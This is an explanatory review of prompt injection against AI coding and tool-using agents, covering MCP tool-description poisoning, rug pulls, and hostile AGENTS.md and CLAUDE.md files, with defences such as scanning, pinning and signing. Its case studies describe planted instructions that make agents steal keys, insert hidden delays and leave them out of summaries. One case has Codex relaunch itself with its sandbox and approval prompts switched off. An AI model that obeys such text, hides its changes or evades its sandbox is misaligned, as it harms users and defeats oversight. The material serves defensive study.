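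Anthropic reports results for Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark that it developed with the security firm Gray Swan and government institutes in the UK and US. According to TechFeed, the benchmark contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and 0.2% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 5. When the attacker had 15 attempts, the rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also notes. A separate test of browser agents found no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark.

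The number of attempts matters because attackers rarely stop at one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results of an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, on which a single attempt worked 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, those rates would have been 38% and 99%, so some situations were evidently more resistant to repeated attacks than others.

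These system-card results cover third-party text in general. They can't replace a measurement of tool descriptions, because InjecAgent's commands almost stopped working when they were moved from a tool's output to its description. Comparing developers is also difficult. When VentureBeat compared what they had published for their spring 2026 models, Anthropic had tested four kinds of agent activity and reported results for repeated attempts, OpenAI had published a single score for one kind, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini.

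### Are more capable models easier to mislead?

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. This is plausible because a weak model may overlook a rule in one tool's description that applies to another tool, or fail to carry out the steps, while a more capable model recognizes that the rule applies and follows it.

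Their best evidence comes from the Qwen3 family, which allowed them to switch reasoning on and off in the same model:

| Model | Attack success without reasoning | Attack success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-14b | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-32b | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-235b | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the rate in all four models, by 22 to 35 percentage points. Nothing else about the models changed, so this is good evidence that reasoning made these particular models easier to exploit.

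The evidence about size is weaker. Among the Qwen3 models, the rate falls from 8b to 14b, rises at 32b and falls again at 235b, with or without reasoning. Comparisons between model families are even harder to interpret because the models differ in training as well as ability. o1-mini, which had the highest rate, was a small version of its generation, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a below-average rate.

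The scoring also favours weak models, because a model that doesn't understand the poisoned description scores as well as one that understands it and ignores it. Of the attacks that failed, 18.9% failed because the model called the poisoned tool itself instead of the legitimate one. These cases counted as resistance even though the attacker had influenced the model.

A model's failure rate can depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 failed 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but only 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's study. Shaikh and Montaruli did not check whether each model could complete the same tasks without an attack, so they can't rule out that R1 did well because it used the tools badly. The same doubt applies to Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model that failed only 4.1% of the time.

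Among the 2026 models, the pattern depends on the developer. Anthropic's newer models failed less than 2% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, from the previous generation, failed 12.5% and 14.5% of the time. Mistral Large 3 failed in 43.7% of tests, up from 21.6% for its predecessor, Mistral Large 2. The much smaller Ministral 3 14B failed in 34.3%. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its most capable broadly deployed model and its most robust to prompt injection.

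So the 2025 claim does not hold in general. Ability helps a model both carry out an attack and recognise one, and the developer's training seems to determine which effect is stronger. Shaikh and Montaruli likewise consider each developer's investment in safety training the best predictor of resistance, although they cannot separate it from other differences between the models.

### What frameworks and clients add

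If frameworks offered real protection, the same model should do better in some than in others. Shaikh and Montaruli found little sign of this overall. Eight of the frameworks and the plain interface had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed for reasons unrelated to any deliberate defence:

- **Pydantic AI (16.6%)** refuses to load two tools with the same name. Fourteen scenarios reused the name of a legitimate tool, so they failed before the model saw anything. Without those 250 blocked tests, the rate would be 25%, about the same as the others.
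- **AG2 (4.6%)** rarely completed the web requests that the model asked for, so nothing reached the stand-in server.
- **smolagents (34.4%)** presents tools to the model as Python code. The researchers suspect that safety training on ordinary tool definitions does not carry over to this format.

Averaging over all the models hides some differences between setups. For a single model, the rates in the nine similar setups typically differed by about 10 percentage points, and for Llama 4 Maverick by 36.5. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a much larger difference after an update added extra operations to a tool's instructions. Using the same model, Claude Code carried out the extra operations in 297 of 300 tasks and OpenCode in none, although both had received the updated instructions and the tools needed to follow them. By contrast, *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites a study in which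 the software around the model explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety results. A framework can evidently make a large difference in a particular setup even if frameworks matter little on average.

Most organisations that maintain frameworks do not consider this their responsibility. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, and all five were rejected. LangChain replied that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework treats MCP servers as trusted, and deepset, which makes Haystack, expects users to vet servers themselves. These replies rest on the argument that installing a server means trusting its author. That argument is weakest for remote and sandboxed servers.

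Huang and colleagues compared finished clients instead of frameworks. Besides stealing files through the addition tool, they tried three other attacks on each of the seven clients. In one, they labeled a tool as highest priority so that it could log every other tool call. In another, they hid the address of an attacker's website behind a "Click here" link. The last used an instruction to make the agent download and run a script.

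| Client | File theft | Logging | Hidden link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

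"Partial" means the attack ran with limits or warnings. The paper gives one verdict for each combination, so the table shows what can happen but not how often.

Some of the verdicts are also weak evidence of how well a client defends itself. Claude Code and Gemini CLI were safe from the hidden link because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers could not produce such links. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script when explicitly instructed to, which differs from obeying a tool description on their own. The paper's conclusion gives Claude Desktop a 0% attack success rate, but the table shows that it only partly resisted the logging attack.

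None of the clients systematically scanned descriptions when a server connected. Cline and Gemini CLI made some checks, and the other five made none. Most of the protection therefore came from the model, much as it did in the frameworks.

### Showing people the full description

Showing users the full description and every input before they approve a tool call would expose the simplest attacks. But none of these experiments measured how often people notice a poisoned description they can see, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

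Asking users for approval probably gives only modest protection. Huang and colleagues point out that people who see many approval requests get used to accepting them. In Claude Desktop and Cline, users also had to scroll sideways to see long input values.

### Scanning descriptions

A scanner checks each description before it reaches the model and rejects or flags anything suspicious. The simplest kind looks for fixed patterns. Shaikh and Montaruli built one that looked for commands that mention a tool or web address, for encoded text, and for descriptions longer than 500 characters. It caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 descriptions (7.2%) from real servers.

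The first check caught every attack that was detected, and the length check caught no others. The encoding check looked for two common formats, but the attackers' text used a different one. Many of the 25 undetected attacks phrased their commands as policies, used another language or placed the text outside the description. Most false alarms came from honest descriptions that mentioned another tool, for example to recommend it for a different kind of file.

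At that rate, an agent with 30 honest tools would get about two false alarms. A developer could make the scanner less sensitive, but it would then miss more attacks.

Another approach is to examine how the model handles the text. Shaikh and Montaruli cite MindGuard, a detector that uses the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each piece of text affects the next. Its developers report a precision of 94% to 99%, so nearly all its alarms were correct. Precision doesn't measure how many attacks a detector misses, though. MindGuard also needs access to the inside of the model, which customers of commercial models don't have.

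Anthropic tested the safeguards around Claude for Chrome, its browser agent, against an attacker that combined several known techniques. Together, the safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 13.8% to 1.9% for Sonnet 4.5. An earlier version had lowered the rates only to 7.6% and 10.8%. So adding safeguards can lower the rate considerably, but doesn't always do so. These figures are for web browsing, and the effect on poisoned tool descriptions could differ.

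### What a perfect score on a small test means

In *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (November 2026), Alfred and Bob describe a pattern scanner that they run every day on the servers their agents use. It caught all 20 poisoned tools planted to test it and flagged none of the 42 real tools on their servers. These results seem better than those of Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner, but they cover too few tools to show that Alfred and Bob's scanner is close to perfect.

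Suppose the scanner misses a share *m* of all poisoned tools. If the 20 planted tools are a random sample, the chance that it catches every one is (1 − *m*)²⁰. With a miss rate of 13.9%, this chance is

(1 − 0.139)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

A scanner that misses about 14% of poisoned tools would still get a perfect score one time in twenty, so at 95% confidence the result rules out only miss rates above about 14%. The same calculation for 42 real tools gives (1 − 0.069)⁴² ≈ 0.05, so the scanner could wrongly flag about 7% of real tools. Dividing three by the number of tests gives roughly the same limits, 15% and 7%.

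A 7% false alarm rate would matter because poisoned tools are presumably rare. A company with 1,000 honest tools and one poisoned tool could get about 70 false alarms and at most one real one. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner misses fewer than 1% of attacks, its makers would have to test it on 299 planted tools and find that it caught them all.

Even these limits are optimistic, because they assume random samples. Somebody chose the planted tools, and attackers may write differently. The 42 real tools came from only four services, and tools from one service tend to resemble each other. Alfred and Bob acknowledge that a command in plain language, with no web address or obvious mention of a secret, could get past the scanner. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner missed attacks of this kind, which is one reason it caught only 44%.

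### Training models to rank their sources

Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system and developer instructions outrank the user's, and text from third parties has no authority of its own. If a web page contains an instruction to send a file somewhere, the agent should treat the instruction as information about the page and carry on with the user's request.

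This training works best when two ranked sources openly conflict. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks in which a user tried to override higher-ranked instructions, and on 3.77% of attacks that used malicious text from third parties. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the attacks differ.

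For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI continued to use adversarial training, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red writes injections and the model learns to resist them while still finishing its task. OpenAI measured a remaining indirect injection rate of 0.21%. GPT-Red also wrote the test attacks, so the figure may be less informative about very different attacks.

Tool descriptions are hard to rank because a model can't use a tool while ignoring its description. One solution would be to let a description govern only its own tool. This would block the email attack but not the one using the addition tool, whose description asked for the SSH key as one of the tool's inputs. To refuse that request, the model has to judge that adding two numbers doesn't require a key.

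Someone who builds an agent on another company's model can't retrain it, but can add a written warning to the prompt. *Weighing the Envelope* describes experiments by Singh and Mittal in which the same change to the prompt made some models safer and others less safe. They compared the warnings with neutral text of the same length and attributed 73% to 86% of the effect to the content and the rest to the structure. Developers should therefore retest a warning when they switch to a new model.

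### Separating servers and limiting the agent

The defences described so far try to stop the model from believing or obeying the attacker. Others limit what happens when it does. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, sorted known attacks by which part of an MCP system could first stop them, then checked where existing defences apply. They found that most defences concentrate on individual tools, leaving gaps in the application that coordinates the agent, the connections between programs, and the registries that distribute servers.

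One option is to connect each agent to only one server, so that a malicious server can't misuse another server's tools. The attacks in MCPTox all depend on a legitimate tool outside the malicious server, and every request that reached the stand-in server in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests went through the legitimate server's web tools. Separation would have stopped all these attacks, but it is a serious limitation, because people connect several servers so that an agent can combine them. For example, a user who wants the agent to read a ticket in one system and send an email through another needs both connected.

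A milder form of separation is to refuse duplicate tool names, as Pydantic AI does. In the study, this blocked all 14 scenarios that relied on a reused name, without judging the text. It would also block two honest servers that both call a tool "search", unless the client added each server's name to its tools' names.

AG2's limits on actions kept its rate of successful attacks low, although its developers had not designed them as a defence. The model still produced the malicious calls, but the framework rarely completed the outgoing ones, though it allowed 24 reads of the planted file. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well agents completed ordinary tasks, so the same limits could also be blocking useful work.

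A deliberate version would use fixed rules outside the model, as MCP's maintainers advise. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions FIDES, a Microsoft system based on information flow control, which tracks where information came from and restricts where it may go. Such rules also have to cover what the agent sends to its tools, because an agent with no email or web tools can still leak a key by passing it to a malicious tool as an ordinary input, as in the addition tool example.

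## Tools that change after approval

A user or scanner can only judge a tool as it is when they approve it, and its developer can change it later. A rug pull is a change that makes an approved tool malicious, as in Invariant's WhatsApp attack. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) attributes the weakness to clients that ask for consent once and afterwards often recognise the tool only by its name.

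A rug pull can take three forms, and a defence against one can miss the others:

- The description changes, so the model reads new instructions under the old name.
- The configuration changes, so the approved name now starts a different program or leads to a different web address.
- The code changes, so the tool does something new while its description and configuration stay the same.

Shen and colleagues catalogue changes to a tool's description, configuration and code, and add that an attacker can work in small steps, none alarming on its own. Of the three, only a changed description is prompt injection. Changed configuration or code can cause harm without giving the model any new instructions, because the program no longer matches what the user approved.

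### How a tool list changes

Rashidi's malicious test server changed a tool's description during a session. At approval, the tool was described only as listing the files in a folder. When the client requested the list of tools again, the tool had the same name, but its description now included an instruction to first read the user's cloud credentials and pass them to another tool.

Under the version of MCP released on 28 July 2026, such a change reaches the model as follows:

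1. The client sends a `tools/list` request and gets back the tools, with a time limit for reusing the answer. The user approves the tools.
2. The server's operator changes a description. If the client has subscribed to change notices, a server that supports them should send one. The notice tells the client that the list has changed, but not which tool or how.
3. The next time the client needs the list, it should fetch a new copy if a notice has arrived or the time limit has run out. Otherwise it can use the copy it has.
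4. The client gives the model the new descriptions.

The standard does not require the client to compare the old and new lists or ask the user about the difference. The client may still ask the user to allow a particular call, but it need not show the description that led the model to make that call. Shen and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

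A client receives even less information about changes made between sessions. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), notices travel over a connection that the client must open and keep open. The official Python software sends each notice once and does not resend it after a dropped connection. When the user restarts the client, it fetches the current tool list, but it cannot detect changes unless it kept a copy of the approved list.

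A dishonest server can skip the change notice and wait for the time limit, which it chooses. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) defines the limit as a hint about freshness and lets servers change their tools before it expires. If an intruder takes over an honest company's server for an hour and sends out a poisoned list with a one-week limit, a client that follows the hint could keep using that list for days after the company has repaired the server, unless a change notice reaches it. By default, Model Context Protocol's Python client stores lists for as long as the server's hint allows.

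### What the July 2026 revision changed

The July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake and the sessions that earlier versions used, so each request now stands on its own. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also includes several changes to tool lists:

- A server may no longer vary its list from one connection to another.
- Clients have to opt in to change notices, over a new kind of connection.
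- Every list comes with a time limit and a marker for whether shared systems may store it.
- Servers should return their tools in the same order each time.

These changes make lists more predictable and easier to store. The revision adds nothing about signing definitions, hashing them or asking the user to approve them again, so the risk of rug pulls stays about the same.

A malicious server can break the rule about connections and show a clean tool list to a security scanner but a poisoned one to everybody else. Even a server that obeys the rule may offer different tools to different accounts, so a review under an administrator's account may not cover the tools an employee's agent receives.

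Many servers have not yet adopted the revision. For *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) contacted 1,000 randomly chosen servers from the official MCP registry, a public directory, in October and again in November. In the second round, they could identify the protocol of 549 servers, and 72.9% of those showed only the old one. Of 422 servers that had shown only the old protocol in October and could still be classified in November, 27 had added the new one, and 16 of those shared a single domain. Clients therefore have to support both versions for now to reach most servers.

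### A new command behind an approved name

To run an MCP server on the user's own computer, a client needs a configuration entry with the server's name and the command that starts it. Cursor can read these entries from a file in the project folder, which anyone with write access to the project can edit. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) of Check Point, a security vendor, found that Cursor asked the user to approve each entry once and then checked only its name. They named the flaw MCPoison.

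In their attack, the attacker adds an entry whose command only prints some text. After a colleague opens the project and approves the entry, the attacker keeps its name but replaces the command with one that opens a remote connection to the colleague's computer. Cursor ran the new command without asking for approval again when the colleague next updated or reopened the project, and again each time the project was opened.

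Cursor itself runs the command, so the attack does not need to deceive a model. The command runs before the server can supply any tool descriptions, so checking them would come too late.

The attacker needs write access to the shared project or to the victim's machine, so most strangers couldn't exploit the flaw. It has a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), and the security firm Tenable reports that nobody exploited it before its disclosure. Check Point told Cursor about the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. When the researchers tested the fixed version, any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt.

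A remote server's configuration contains a web address instead of a command, and the address can change too. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) studied the official registry's version history up to August 2026. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a routine move from a takeover. A client that looks up the name again would connect to the new host, while one that keeps the old address is unaffected.

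### An email tool with one extra line

In September 2025 Koi, which sells software for blocking malicious packages, reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark, an email-sending service, publishes the code of its MCP server. A developer with no stated connection to Postmark copied that code and released it as `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages.

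Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked normally. The only change Koi found in version 1.0.16 was an added line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer. The agent called the same tool as before and saw the email go out, with no sign of the extra recipient. OSV, a public vulnerability database, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025).

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. These dates suggest that the package was clean for only two days, although Koi describes the case as a pattern in which a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious.

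Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were copied each day, but the only measured figure behind that estimate is 1,500 downloads a week. Koi assumed that a fifth of those downloads were in active use, by about 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox, an email security company, puts total downloads before the package's removal at 1,643. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but that did not remove it from computers that already had it.

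### Pinning the approved version

A client can detect many of these changes by pinning, which means recording exactly what the user approved and checking later versions against that record. The client can compare hashes, which are short, fixed-length codes computed from a text, instead of the full texts. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, changing even one letter in the text always produces a different hash in practice.

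Suppose the developer of the online shop approves this tool from her issue tracker:

- Name: `create_issue`
- Description: "Creates an issue in the tracker."
- Input schema: one text parameter, `title`

The client joins the three parts in a fixed format and computes

*h* = SHA-256(name, description, schema)

The client stores *h* with her approval. At each new connection, and whenever it fetches the tool list during a session, it repeats the calculation on what the server has just sent. If the result equals *h*, the model gets the tool. If somebody has added a sentence telling the agent to put a password file in the title, the result differs. The client keeps the tool from the model, shows the developer the old and new text, and asks for her approval again.

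The fixed format matters because two copies of a schema can mean the same thing but differ in spacing or field order. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, got 34 false reports of changed text because a check handled spaces differently from the program that had stored the hashes.

The hash also has to cover everything the model reads, including parameter names, which Kosman used to steal a key. A tool with a new name has no stored hash, so the client should require approval for it too. Otherwise an attacker could leave every approved tool unchanged and add one whose description changes how the model uses the others.

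Hashing tool definitions would have exposed the change in Rashidi's file-listing tool. To catch MCPoison, the client also has to hash the configuration entry, or compare it in full, before running the command. For `postmark-mcp`, pinning the package's exact version and a hash of its files is useful. A user who had pinned version 1.0.15 would have kept a working email tool, although an impostor had published it. Kraishan recommends that clients pin packages this way and also pin the host of each remote server.

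Pinning a server's package doesn't remove the need to pin its tool descriptions, because a server can change them without any change to the package. Invariant's fact server, for example, switched descriptions on its second start.

Pinning offers no protection if the first version was already poisoned. If the user had approved Invariant's addition tool, the client would have stored the hash of the malicious description and found a match at every later check. Pinning only detects changes, so the first review still has to catch any malicious instructions.

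It also fails if only the code on a remote server changes, because the client never receives that code and so cannot hash it. If `postmark-mcp` had run on its developer's own server, the extra line would have left the name, description, schema and web address unchanged.

### Signed and versioned definitions

With pinning, the client can tell that a definition has changed but not who changed it. ETDI, the extension to MCP that Bhatt and colleagues propose, adds a digital signature. For each version of a tool, the toolmaker uses a private key to sign the name, description, schemas, version number and list of permissions. The toolmaker gives clients the matching public key, which they use to check that the holder of the private key signed this exact text.

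Any change requires a new version number and a new signature. The client stores the approved version and its hash, and then handles the next definition it receives like this:

- If the signature is invalid, it rejects the tool.
- If the version number is new, it asks the user to approve the new version.
- If the version number is the same but the hash differs, it records possible tampering and asks again.
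- If the version is older than the approved one, it follows a policy that allows it, warns the user or blocks it.

A signature helps most when the attacker is not the toolmaker. An attacker who breaks into a server but lacks the private key cannot sign a poisoned description. Signing could also have shown that `postmark-mcp` did not come from Postmark, if the client had Postmark's key and the user expected its signature. Signing would not stop a toolmaker who turns malicious, who can sign the new version too.

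Bhatt and colleagues illustrate rug pulls with a wallpaper tool that starts searching the user's documents for financial information. The maker changes only the code and keeps the old version number, so a signature on the tool's definition would still be valid. ETDI can optionally include a hash of the service's published interface, meaning the requests it accepts and the data it returns. The hash would reveal a new kind of request, but not a change in how the service handles existing ones. Enforcing the tool's permissions would help more in this case, because changing the wallpaper does not require access to documents. It would help less against `postmark-mcp`, which could not work without permission to send email.

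| Remedy | Description changes | Configuration changes | Local code changes | Remote code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP change notice | Only if the server sends it | No | No | No |
| Hash of the tool definition | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hash of the configuration entry | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed package version and file hash | Only if the new text is in the package | No | Yes | No |
| Signed, versioned definition | Yes | No | Only if the signed interface changes | Only if the signed interface changes |

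"Yes" means that the client can detect the change. Detection helps only if the client then stops and someone makes a sensible decision. ETDI also requires toolmakers to manage their keys and clients to check the signatures, whereas a client can start pinning without anyone else's cooperation.

### When most changes are harmless

Developers fix mistakes, add parameters and retire old tools, and every update changes a hash. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents cope with changing servers, found that 32.5% of the tools in the servers' first versions had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% were gone. At that rate, a user who pinned 30 of the original tools would have to review about ten of them again, some more than once.

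The registry's own records change less often. Bharti followed 19,099 servers over 89 days and found that 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days. Among servers with enough observations, three quarters of the entries never changed. Kraishan reports a higher figure, with 40.6% of servers changing a description or web address while keeping the same name, but it covers only servers with several versions and counts any change in their history. Neither study measures how often the text read by models changes, because the registry stores a short summary of each server and no tool definitions.

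Almost all of these updates are probably innocent. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers for openly malicious tool descriptions and found none, though the scan could not detect disguised ones. A user who has approved ten harmless changes in a row has little reason to read the eleventh closely, and an attacker can hide a new instruction among ordinary corrections. Cursor's fix asks the user to approve every change, even an added space. This is the safest rule for a single change, but over many changes people may learn to click without reading, which none of these studies tested.

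A client could ask for approval less often by ignoring minor edits, but it would need to recognise them reliably, and adding one short sentence is enough to redirect an email. Bharti recommends that a changed hash trigger an automatic review, at least in scanners that check registry descriptions. About 39 descriptions a day changed across the whole registry, few enough for a program to examine every one and pass only the suspicious changes to a person. The program would still miss what other scanners miss.

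## Instruction files in project folders

Codex, Claude Code and similar coding agents look for instruction files in project folders when they start, and treat the contents as directions from the people who run the project. An attacker only has to get a text file with the expected name into the right folder to change the instructions an agent follows there. Changing an approved tool is harder because it requires control of the tool's server, package or configuration entry.

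### What the files are for

Developers write instruction files so they don't have to explain the same things in every session. Anthropic advises adding a line to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when a new colleague would need the same information.

Galster and colleagues found instruction files in 90.6% of repositories (shared project folders) set up for coding agents, according to *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a study of how developers review these files. Their benefit is less certain. The same paper cites tests by Gloaguen and colleagues in which instruction files did not significantly improve agents' success at programming tasks but raised the cost of running the model by over 20%. Those tests mainly measure whether a repair works, so they could miss other benefits, such as code that follows the team's conventions.

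Most products started with a file name of their own. *Agent Instruction Files* (2026) gives the names as of May 2026:

| Agent | File it reads in the project |
|---|---|
| Codex | AGENTS.md |
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md |
| Gemini CLI | GEMINI.md |
| Cursor | Rules files in `.cursor/rules` |
| GitHub Copilot | `.github/copilot-instructions.md` |
| Windsurf | `.windsurfrules` |

Several of these products now use AGENTS.md. Augment Code, which sells a coding agent, points out that the AGENTS.md specification does not define which file takes precedence when a project contains more than one. Two agents working in the same folder can therefore follow different rules.

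### Which files load, and in what order

Claude Code combines all the files it finds. If the developer of the online shop starts a session in the shop's payments folder, they enter the context window in this order:

1. a company-wide file, if her employer has installed one;
2. her personal file, which applies to all her projects;
3. the CLAUDE.md in each folder above the payments folder, starting from the top;
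4. the CLAUDE.md in the payments folder itself.

A folder can also hold a CLAUDE.local.md for private notes, which Claude reads after the CLAUDE.md in the same folder. Claude reads instruction files in subfolders only when it opens something there. The most specific instructions come last, but this order does not give them priority, and Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two that contradict each other. Codex similarly reads the user's personal file before the project's, according to Inventive HQ.

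Until September 2026, Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md unless a CLAUDE.md imported it. Sarajčić (2026), in *I don't want AGENTS.md*, quotes the 18 September announcement that version 2.1.277 would use AGENTS.md where there was no CLAUDE.md. At first this did not work for everyone. Szypowicz (2026), in *Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only when telemetry is on*, put a code word into an AGENTS.md in an otherwise empty folder and asked Claude for the word. With usage reporting switched off, Claude Code skipped the file without a warning. According to Anthropic's documentation, this problem ended with version 2.1.281.

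By default, Claude Code now reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the current folder or any folder above it. The developer's personal file and the company-wide file don't count. If she adds a CLAUDE.local.md for her own notes, she switches off the team's AGENTS.md for herself, perhaps without noticing. When Claude Code loads an AGENTS.md at the start of an interactive session, it displays the file's path. Users can set it to read both kinds of file or only CLAUDE.md.

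The change saves teams from keeping two copies of the same text, but it also lets one hostile AGENTS.md reach both Codex and Claude Code.

### Why the files carry more weight than other documents

When an agent opens an ordinary document, the model calls a tool, and the text is labelled as tool output. Instruction files are loaded automatically, and Codex gives their text the user role. Claude Code sends it as a "system reminder", which Anthropic describes as text inside a user message or, with some models, a separate message with the system role. When it is sent as a separate system message, text from the project folder has a higher-ranking label than anything the developer types.

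The main file also still applies after Claude Code summarises a long session. Its style may make models more likely to follow it, since people write instruction files as orders, and Ye and colleagues found that models infer a text's role largely from its style.

Instruction files don't guarantee that an agent will follow them. Anthropic calls the files "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends that anything that must be blocked be handled by hooks, small programs that run regardless of what the model decides. An agent may therefore not follow a team's rule against opening the password file or an attacker's command to open it.

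### A shared rules file with invisible text

Developers copy rules files from public collections much as they copy code. In March 2025 Pillar Security, which sells security software for AI systems, demonstrated an attack that exploits this habit and named it "Rules File Backdoor". Its researchers wrote a rules file for Cursor that seemed to contain only a request to follow good practice in web pages. They hid further instructions in Unicode characters that editors do not display, a trick that Rehberger also used in a tool description. The hidden instructions were to add a script from the attacker's website to each page and not to mention it. When the researchers asked Cursor for a simple web page, it included the script and did not mention it.

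The researchers repeated the attack on GitHub Copilot. Cursor and GitHub replied that users are responsible for reviewing what the agent suggests. GitHub later added a warning that appears when someone views a file containing hidden characters on its website. In the two more recent cases below, the attackers used plain text instead of hidden characters.

### A dependency that writes the file

Most programs use packages written by other people, known as dependencies, whose code runs as part of the program. In NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in April 2026, the company's red team (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses) used a dependency to plant an instruction file. NVIDIA recommends two of its own tools as part of the remedy. The attack on Codex ran as follows:

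1. The team wrote a small program that prints "Hello, World!" and gave it a malicious library of their own making.
2. A developer asked Codex to change the greeting.
3. During the build, the library's code ran. It looked for a setting that marks Codex's working environment and did nothing if the setting was missing, so a developer who tried the library in an ordinary environment would have noticed nothing.
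4. The library wrote an AGENTS.md that ordered agents to add a five-minute delay to the program, ignore the user's request and leave the delay out of every summary.
5. Codex added the delay, along with a comment asking AI summarisers not to mention it.

The summary of the pull request, the proposed change that colleagues review, did not mention the delay. The altered program that NVIDIA published still had the original greeting. The team had switched off the agent's internet access, but the attack did not need it because the harmful change was in the code that Codex returned.

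This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. Anyone who read the changed lines could also see the delay and the odd comment. The attack hides them only from a reviewer who relies on the summary, and relying on it is more tempting when agents produce many changes a day.

### A file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, described the third case in *Markdown Is the New Executable*. Its software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing `function-color`, an npm package already known to be malicious. The agent was following instructions in the customer's Downloads folder, in an AGENTS.md file that somebody had written to look like ordinary engineering notes. No code from the package ran.

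How the file got there is unknown. Forever Security blames the web in the subtitle of its report, and the researchers showed that a web page can make a browser save a file in Downloads without a click, with a name and contents set by the page. They did not show that this happened to the customer. The file could also have arrived inside a downloaded project, or another program could have written it.

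Everything else comes from the firm's own tests. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), an article on a German technology site, gives the rates and notes that nobody has checked them independently.

**Codex**, running in an isolated virtual machine, followed the customer's actual file in over 90% of attempts. It added an MCP server to its own settings, with a start command that installed the malicious package. Codex's sandbox blocked the download, so the model started a second copy of Codex with the sandbox and the approval requests switched off. The settings apply to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions in any project would load the same entry.

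**Claude Code** received a different file, a CLAUDE.md prepared for the test, with instructions to change the address where it sends its requests. The new address sent the requests and the user's login token to the researchers' server, and the researchers then used the token to act as that user. Claude Code wrote the new address in about half of the attempts. It normally needs the user's approval to make this change and often refuses. The researchers got their own code to run within the same session in about a fifth of attempts.

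The figures of 90% and one half can't be used to rank the two products, because the files, goals and definitions of success all differed. The Claude Code result also seems to conflict with Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026), which lists a January 2026 fix that stopped project settings from redirecting requests in this way. The two accounts are consistent if the fix covered only folders the user had not yet trusted, but neither firm addresses this.

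Forever Security also reports that about half of its customers run an agent inside the Downloads folder. Its customers are companies, and a company would count even if only one employee had done this once, so the share of sessions at risk could be far smaller.

In *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, Marc David (2026) advises people never to start an agent in Downloads or in any folder they don't control. This advice is easy to follow and would have prevented the incident regardless of how the file got there.

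### When the agent rewrites its own instructions

An attacker who can't write to the folder may be able to get the agent to do it. Public software projects let anyone post an "issue", which is a bug report or a request, and developers often ask an agent to fix the problem described in one. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested what happens when the issue is malicious.

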